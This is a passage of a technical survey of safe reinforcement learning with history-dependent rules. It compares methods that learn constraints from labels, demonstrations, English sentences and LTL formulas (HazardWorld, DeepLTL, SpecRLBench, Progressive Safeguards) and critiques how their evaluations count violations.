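Zhang and colleagues write that the baselines cannot express the rule as a reward for single steps, but this is true only for the state the baselines were given. If the state included one extra bit recording whether the agent had visited the waypoint, a program could apply the penalty when the agent entered the goal corner before visiting it. Testing a baseline with this bit would show whether negative examples are a better way to learn the rule or whether the penalty was just badly placed.

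In their conclusion, they claim no formal guarantees and say that the method does not handle arbitrary temporal logic rules. They also say that differences in tuning may have affected the comparison. They recommend combining the method with a shield or another component that can provide guarantees.

A related experiment in the same paper provides evidence on whether agents come to depend on their shields. Its rule is an invariant that forbids entering a circular danger zone. During training, a filter blocked or replaced unsafe actions, or the program marked them as negative examples, or both. Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents without the filter or the marking. Almost all versions of GCSL-NF still reached their goals and avoided the core of the zone, so the policy itself had learned to stay away, at least for one fixed zone.

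### Demonstrations

Demonstrations show only permitted behavior, so inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers from an expert's trajectories which actions the expert must have regarded as forbidden. Low and Kumar trace this approach to Malik et al. (2021) and name two limitations. An expert may find it hard to demonstrate good behavior when the environment's dynamics are complex or unknown, and the methods they cite give each state-action pair a fixed score for whether it is allowed.

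A fixed score cannot represent a precedence rule. In the three-cell example, an obedient expert leaves J once to the right and once to the left, so the learner has to treat both moves as permitted. The learner can then go straight to A, which the expert never did. A bit recording whether the agent has visited B would distinguish the two visits to J, but the learner would have to know in advance that this bit matters.

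Even with the right memory, demonstrations are indirect evidence. An expert who always visits B first might be following a rule or might like B. The learner has to assume that the expert wants the reward and would have taken the shorter route if nothing forbade it. Suppose that without a rule the expert chooses each route with a probability proportional to $e^{10R}$, where $R$ is the discounted reward (again 1 on the direct route and 0.9801 through B). The expert would then go through B 45% of the time. Five demonstrations, all through B, would have a probability of about 2%, so the learner could begin to suspect a rule. A single trajectory that went straight to A and was labeled "unsafe" would be enough to show that a rule exists.

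The demonstrations also fit several rules. If every demonstration starts in J, the expert always enters A on the third move, so "do not enter A in the first two moves" fits them just as well. A demonstration that starts in B and reaches A on the second move would rule this out. Demonstrations from varied starting points can therefore be more informative than many repetitions of the same route.

### Sentences in HazardWorld

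In HazardWorld, the environment from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, the agent receives an English sentence at the start of each episode. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote these sentences as warnings, in their own words, after seeing a picture of the environment and a description of a danger. They wrote 984 warnings for the grid version and 2,381 for a robot version built on Safety Gym, for about $1,500 in total.

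One of the budgetary texts allows the agent to walk on lava up to five times, and one of the relational texts requires it to stay more than two steps away from water. A typical sequential text is "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." The paper opens with a precedence rule, "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", but the workers' instructions for sequential texts describe only triggers.

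The grid has 13×13 cells, and the agent sees a 7×7 area around itself. It collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. In the test, the maps and the wording of the rules are new and the key is worth −3, so the agent has to relearn its task while following unfamiliar sentences.

The agent, POLCO, has two parts. A constraint interpreter takes the sentence and the current view as input, marks the cells forbidden at that moment, and estimates how many violations the sentence allows. A policy network then chooses an action from the view, the marked cells and a running count of violations. For sequential rules, the interpreter also uses a long short-term memory (LSTM), another kind of recurrent network, to track the states the agent has visited. Once the agent has stepped on grass, the interpreter should begin to mark the water. The policy network needs no memory of its own because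 the interpreter tracks progress through the rule, as a rule automaton would.

While a random agent explores the maps, the program labels the cells that are actually forbidden at each step, and the interpreter trains on these labels as well as the sentences. Only the policy network has to rely on the interpreter's predictions.

Overall, POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and had 1.8 times fewer violations. The paper shows results for each of the three families of rule only in charts, and its text adds few details. When the agents kept their original task but received new sentences, POLCO had the fewest violations. For relational and sequential rules, it also earned the most reward among the agents that kept to the limit.

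The comparison on sequential rules gives POLCO an advantage because the main baseline has no memory. The baseline uses only the sentence and the current view, so it has no information about whether the agent has already walked on grass. It could obey a rule against entering water after walking on grass only by always avoiding one or the other. A baseline with a recurrent policy would show whether the separate interpreter helps beyond providing memory.

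The violation measure also misses some violations because it averages over episodes. It subtracts the limit from the average number of violations per episode and sets negative results to zero. If the limit is five steps on lava, an agent that takes ten in half of its episodes and none in the rest breaks the rule half the time, but it averages five and so gets a perfect score of zero.

### What later language models added

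Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, replaced the interpreter with pretrained language models. GPT-3.5 shortens the sentence to its essential meaning. A smaller model then converts the shortened sentence and a written description of what the agent is currently doing into vectors. If the two vectors are similar enough, the program counts a violation. The agent, PPO-CP, learns from these predicted costs with a Lagrangian method, without access to the true ones.

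Lou and colleagues' method handles vaguer and wordier sentences than earlier methods, but they did not test it on the sequential rules. They tested it on HazardWorld's grid and on a robot task from Safety-Gymnasium, with 20 sentences for each. In every episode the rule is to avoid one kind of hazard, so all of the rules tested are invariants.

The method could not judge a sequential rule anyway. The description "the agent steps on water" is equally similar to "no water after grass" whether or not the agent has been on grass. To fix this, the program would have to identify which past events are relevant and include them in the description.

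Within these limits, the predictions were fairly accurate. On a grid with randomly scattered hazards, the program detected 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. The detection rate was only 86.6% before Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on pairs of sentences. On a map with a single safe path through lava, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode with the shortening step and 6.8 times without it.

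Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but neither matched the full method. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about how well a current model would judge a violation, or whether it could do so from a description of the whole episode.

*From Text to Trajectory* (2024) criticises earlier methods for failing to handle different kinds of textual constraint in a single framework. It uses credit assignment, which works out how much each step contributed to an outcome. The paper presents this as the first such use in safe reinforcement learning, to its authors' knowledge, but Low and Kumar had already described their safety model in terms of credit assignment.

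### When the learned rule is wrong

The methods differ in what they need from people and in how they fail.

| Evidence | What the learner receives | What holds the memory | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory labels (Low and Kumar) | About 400,000 verdicts per task | The summary $h_t$ | Blaming the wrong step, or misjudging unfamiliar trajectories |
| Negative examples (GCSL-NF) | A program that checks trajectories and parts of them | Nothing | Discouraging good actions because they belong to a bad trajectory |
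| Demonstrations, with fixed scores | An expert's trajectories | Nothing | Permitting an action everywhere because it was once allowed |
| Sentences (HazardWorld) | Texts, and the forbidden cells during training | An LSTM and a running count | Marking the wrong cells, or losing count |
| Sentences (Lou and colleagues) | Texts and written descriptions of the current step | Nothing | False alarms about harmless steps |

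Flagging permitted actions as violations makes an agent too cautious, and missing real violations makes it unsafe. In some of their tasks, Lou and colleagues found that PPO-CP broke the rule less often than agents that learned from the true costs. They suggest that the program misclassified some risky but permitted actions as violations, so the agent learned to avoid those too. An evaluation based only on violations would then rank the faulty costs above the true ones.

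False alarms account for more of the predicted cost as an agent improves. If one in ten steps was a violation when Lou and colleagues measured their program's accuracy, their figures would imply a false alarm on about 1.2% of safe steps. If training then reduces violations to one step in a hundred and the error rates stay the same, the program would raise about 12 false alarms and 10 correct ones per 1,000 steps. Even a perfectly safe agent would collect a predicted cost of almost 4 in a 300-step episode. If the cost limit is lower than that, the multiplier keeps rising until the agent also avoids the harmless situations that trigger false alarms.

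When a rule depends on past events, a single labelling mistake can affect many later steps. A program that mislabels a floor tile as lava makes an error that affects one step, but if it mislabels the tile as grass under the rule "no water after grass", it forbids water for the rest of the episode. With a 1% chance of such a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%. If the program misses a step on grass, the rule stays off until the agent touches grass again. Under a sliding-window rule, a mistake has no effect once it leaves the window.

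An agent that falsely remembers touching grass will avoid water unnecessarily. This does not break the rule, so the safety probability does not reveal the error. An evaluator can test for it by placing water on the shortest route to the goal in episodes where the agent has not touched grass, and counting how often the agent takes a detour.

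## Do agents obey rules they never met in training?

Most of the agents described so far learned to obey a single rule. A hospital robot trained this way would need retraining every time the hospital changed its rules. The alternative is to train one policy $\pi(a \mid s, \varphi)$ that takes a formula $\varphi$ as input along with the state. The policy is trained on a sample of formulas, then tested on others without further training. HazardWorld did the same with English sentences instead of formulas.

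A test can differ from training in several ways. Suppose a policy was trained on formulas such as "avoid a until b" and "avoid c until d, then reach e".

- **New combinations:** "avoid c until b, then reach d" rearranges familiar labels and operators.
- **Longer sequences:** the agent has to reach ten goals in order, but never had more than three in training.
- **New labels:** "avoid f until b" mentions an f that no training formula contained.
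- **New environments:** the formula is familiar, but the map, the sensors or the robot has changed.

### Two ways to follow an unseen formula

LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) uses LTL progression, which rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfulfilled part remains. A neural network encodes the structure of the remaining formula, and the policy uses this encoding to choose an action.

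*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) translates the formula into an automaton and lists the paths that lead to success. It turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence, which specifies the labels the agent should reach at each stage and those it must avoid until then.

One example is the rule "avoid a until b, then reach c", written $\neg a\; U\; (b \wedge F\,c)$. Its automaton has four states: waiting for b, waiting for c, done and failed. The table shows a run by an agent that obeys the rule.

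| Label reached | Remaining formula (LTL2Action) | Remaining sequence (DeepLTL) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $\neg a\; U\; (b \wedge F\,c)$ | Reach b and avoid a, then reach c |
| d | $\neg a\; U\; (b \wedge F\,c)$ | Reach b and avoid a, then reach c |
| b | $F\,c$ | Reach c |
| a | $F\,c$ | Reach c |
| c | True | Nothing left |

The visit to *a* is harmless because the agent has already been to *b*. If the agent had reached *a* before *b*, LTL2Action would have rewritten the formula to "false", and DeepLTL would have had no path left.

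In both methods, a program tracks the past, so the policy needs no memory of its own. The program also interprets the formula's logic exactly. DeepLTL's policy only has to generalise to new reach-avoid sequences.

### How DeepLTL learns and chooses

DeepLTL trains on reach-avoid sequences rather than formulas, drawing a random sequence at the start of each episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. A recurrent network encodes the sequence in reverse, because the first stages matter most for the next action.

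If a formula can be satisfied in several ways, the agent estimates the value of each sequence from its current position and follows the best one. Jackermeier and Abate tested this with a robot that had to reach a green or a yellow region without touching blue first, and also visit magenta, in a layout that made green the riskier choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, LTL2Action in 50.2%, and GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that ignores prohibitions when it plans its goals, in 9.2%.

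DeepLTL's rewards still allow some risk. In this environment the discount factor is 0.998. Suppose a direct route takes 200 steps and has a probability $p$ of touching a forbidden region halfway, while a safe detour takes 400 steps. The direct route is worth more if

$$(1-p)\cdot 0.998^{200} - p \cdot 0.998^{100} > 0.998^{400},$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 15%. Jackermeier and Abate chose this discounting to favour fast solutions, and note that their method also works with eventual discounting.

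The DeepLTL paper tested longer sequences than those used in training, which had at most three stages. The test environment was a 7×7 grid with twelve letters, each on two cells. DeepLTL reached twelve letters in order in 98% of episodes. When it had to reach six letters and avoid a different letter before each, it succeeded in 95% of episodes, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action.

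A large automaton doesn't necessarily make a formula hard. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of episodes on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, but in only 82% on "avoid a, b, c, d and e until f, then reach g". The first formula can be satisfied in more than one way, including one that never requires the agent to avoid more than three letters at once. The second forbids five letters at once, and training on this grid never included more than three. Few of the failures can be due to impossible maps, since forbidden cells surround the starting cell on only about one map in a thousand.

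Some formulas are too long to translate into a complete automaton, because the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) constructs the automaton as the agent proceeds, and reports success on complex specifications where existing methods fail.

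### What SpecRLBench tests

Each of these methods had its own tests until *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on the same tasks. The benchmark has 19 variants of three environments. Letter is a grid like the one above, with a limit of 75 steps. In Zone, a robot has up to 1,000 steps to move among regions of four colours. In Arm, a seven-joint robot arm moves among coloured regions in three dimensions.

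In the finite tasks, the agent must reach goals in a fixed order while obeying prohibitions of the form "avoid x until y". These are precedence rules that also require the agent to reach y eventually. In the endless tasks, the agent must respond to one region by visiting another, revisit regions forever, or stay in one, and every task bans certain regions throughout. The benchmark has no deadlines, counts or sliding windows.

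Besides LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL, the comparison includes RAD-embeddings, which encodes the whole automaton, and GenZ-LTL, which shows the policy only the current stage and treats that stage's prohibition as a hard constraint. GenZ-LTL therefore reduces a precedence rule to an invariant that changes when the agent reaches a goal. The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL and the benchmark.

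Guo and colleagues count an episode as a success if it satisfies the formula, a violation if it breaks a safety condition, and neither if it runs out of time first. Their violation rate is the share of episodes that end in a violation, so subtracting it from one gives the safety probability. The table shows the percentage of episodes with each outcome. "Familiar" formulas come from the training distribution, and "new" ones do not.

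| Method | Letter, familiar | Letter, new | Zone, familiar | Zone, new | Arm, familiar | Arm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 / 13 / 28 | 1 / 23 / 76 | 58 / 21 / 21 | 4 / 40 / 56 | 37 / 13 / 50 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 / 7 / 17 | 66 / 10 / 24 | 85 / 9 / 6 | 63 / 11 / 26 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 / 8 / 1 | 79 / 11 / 10 | 92 / 6 / 2 | 69 / 15 / 16 | 96 / 1 / 3 | 75 / 2 / 23 |
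| DeepLTL | 83 / 3 / 14 | 70 / 3 / 27 | 84 / 9 / 7 | 71 / 13 / 16 | 98 / 1 / 1 | 95 / 2 / 3 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 0 / 2 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 98 / 1 / 1 | 96 / 1 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

On Letter, DeepLTL's success rate fell by 13 percentage points on new formulas because more episodes ran out of time. It didn't break the rules more often. Its successful episodes took only about 14 of the 75 steps on average, so the agent probably got stuck in many of the others. RAD-embeddings succeeded more often than DeepLTL but broke the rules almost four times as often, a difference that can't be seen from success rates alone.

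DeepLTL's own paper reports success rates and several efficiency measures, but no violation rates. The main results for ACQL don't list violations separately either. Jackermeier and Abate take DeepLTL's higher success rates as a sign that it handles safety constraints better. That may be true, but an agent can also raise its success rate by getting stuck less often.

### Are the new formulas new, or just longer?

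The familiar formulas in the benchmark's list ask for two or three goals, 2.6 on average, and the new ones for five. Even an agent that understood both equally well would fail more often on the longer ones. If DeepLTL is equally reliable on every goal, its 83% success on familiar Letter formulas predicts

$$0.83^{5/2.6} = 0.70$$

on the new ones, which is exactly the measured rate. The same rough calculation comes within about two percentage points for DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL in all three environments, so their losses give little sign that new combinations confused them.

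Performance fell more for the methods that encode the whole remaining task. RAD-embeddings reached 75% on Arm instead of the expected 92% or so, and LTL2Action almost never succeeded on Letter, where its expected success rate was 36%. Either the new structure or the greater length of the tasks could have caused problems for their encoders. Testing new combinations of only two or three goals would help distinguish between these causes.

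Guo and colleagues also varied sequence length and the number of letters to avoid separately on Letter. As sequences grew from two to ten goals, success fell for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL. Adding letters to avoid substantially increased violations for every method except GenZ-LTL, which had the fewest violations but still completed fewer tasks.

DeepLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes with six goals in its own paper, but in 70% with five goals on the benchmark's Letter grid. The gap is unexplained, though the benchmark's formulas often forbid two letters at once, and Guo and colleagues retrained the methods with different settings. They also had a competing method of their own, so an independent run would help settle which figure is more representative.

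### Endless tasks and several robots

In endless tasks, agents have to keep obeying their rules long after they first reach a goal. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation for GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, in that order.

| Environment | Respond to a region | Revisit regions | Stay in a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 47 / 21 / 1 | 56 / 37 / 3 | Not tested |
| Zone | 44 / 32 / 5 | 46 / 34 / 4 | 23 / 17 / 4 |
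| Arm | 20 / 6 / 1 | 25 / 6 / 0 | 18 / 3 / 0 |

Most of these tasks have only an invariant as their safety rule, but the response task on Letter adds a history-dependent one. For example, after each visit to a, the agent must avoid d until it reaches e. All three methods still broke the rules less often on this task than on one where they had to revisit five letters while avoiding six others.

The episodes are also long. In Zone's staying task, DeepLTL averaged 7,039 visits to accepting automaton states, so some episodes lasted at least that many steps. Even a small risk per step adds up over an episode that long.

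Guo and colleagues also ran policies trained with one robot on several robots at once, while a central program tracked the joint task. When the robots had to reach regions together, DeepLTL succeeded in 51% of episodes and broke a safety condition in 2%. In the remaining 47%, the robots broke no safety condition but did not finish the task. The policies could not communicate, so one robot could not know when to wait for another.

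### New labels and new environments

SpecRLBench places its letters and regions at random in every episode, so the layout is always new. Its tests with other robots and sensors are a weaker form of generalisation. Each robot needs its own training, because a policy for a wheeled car cannot control a four-legged robot, which has different actions. These tests also used only familiar formulas. Success fell and violations rose when the robots were harder to control, when cameras replaced distance sensors, and when the regions moved.

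Guo and colleagues leave unseen labels to future work. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by giving labels numerical parameters. The policy learns "at position $(x, y)$" and receives the coordinates as numbers, instead of learning a separate label for every place. The policy can then act on a position it never met in training, but not on a new kind of label, such as "near a person".

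On tasks where a robot arm moves coloured cubes, PlatoLTL succeeded in 76% to 97% of episodes, depending on the formula. It almost never succeeded without additional rewards for getting closer to each goal. Cloete and colleagues report only success rates and numbers of steps for these tasks, so readers can't tell whether the failed episodes broke a rule.

Combinations of labels can also be new. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) notes that DeepLTL treats "a and b at the same time" as a separate goal, even if it has already learned to reach a and b individually. The paper's own method encodes the "and", so the policy can reuse what it has learned about a and b.

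All but one of these methods rely on a program that supplies correct labels. The exception, *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), trains a network to recognise the labels from raw observations while the policy learns to follow formulas. Such an agent can fail on a new formula because it mislabels its observations, even if it could have followed the formula with correct labels.

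### Progressive Safeguards

Another approach lets the agent practise each new rule, starting from what it learned under earlier ones. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses automata called safeguards to penalise the agent for violations. Training begins with simple safeguards and gradually adds exceptions.

In a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, the first two safeguards forbid lava and creepers (hostile creatures). A later safeguard allows lava once the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The last also allows creepers once the agent has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table. Moves go as intended 95% of the time and in a random direction otherwise.

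When the automaton enters a state $q$ that the agent has never experienced, the agent estimates the value of each action from the $k$ preceding automaton states:

$$Q\big((s,q),a\big) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Gamma^{\,i-1}\, Q\big((s,q_{-i}),a\big).$$

Here $q_{-i}$ is the state $i$ steps back in the automaton, and $\Gamma$, which is at most 1, gives less weight to older states. So an agent that learned to avoid lava before collecting wood keeps avoiding it afterwards, until it learns from experience that lava has become safe.

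This inherited caution works well here because each new state in the grid only adds permissions. Under a trigger such as "no water after grass", the agent would still treat water as safe after reaching grass, and it would have to break the rule to learn otherwise.

Omi and colleagues compared this gradual training with training only on the final safeguard. They call the second approach "zero-shot", although its agent was tested on the same rule it trained on. In the grid, gradual training led to a higher return and fewer violations. It also led to the fewest violations in a game built on VizDoom, where the agent needs a shield before it may touch lava, and both a shield and a weapon before it may face an enemy. Its reward there matched that of an agent trained without safeguards.

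The paper says that the agent adapts to new specifications with "a small number of training samples", but doesn't say how many. Its charts show reward and violations during training, which is useful for judging how safely an agent learns, but they don't show how often an agent would obey an unseen safeguard before practising it.

The third experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether short pieces of network code were safe to deploy. The first instruction allowed any port and address. The second required port 8080, and the third also ruled out addresses that accept connections from anywhere. The model received a reward of 10 for a correct verdict and −10 for a wrong one. It learned when the instructions were introduced gradually, but earned no meaningful reward when trained only on the third instruction. The rules did become stricter, but the experiment does not test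 a history-dependent rule because each verdict depends only on the code being judged.
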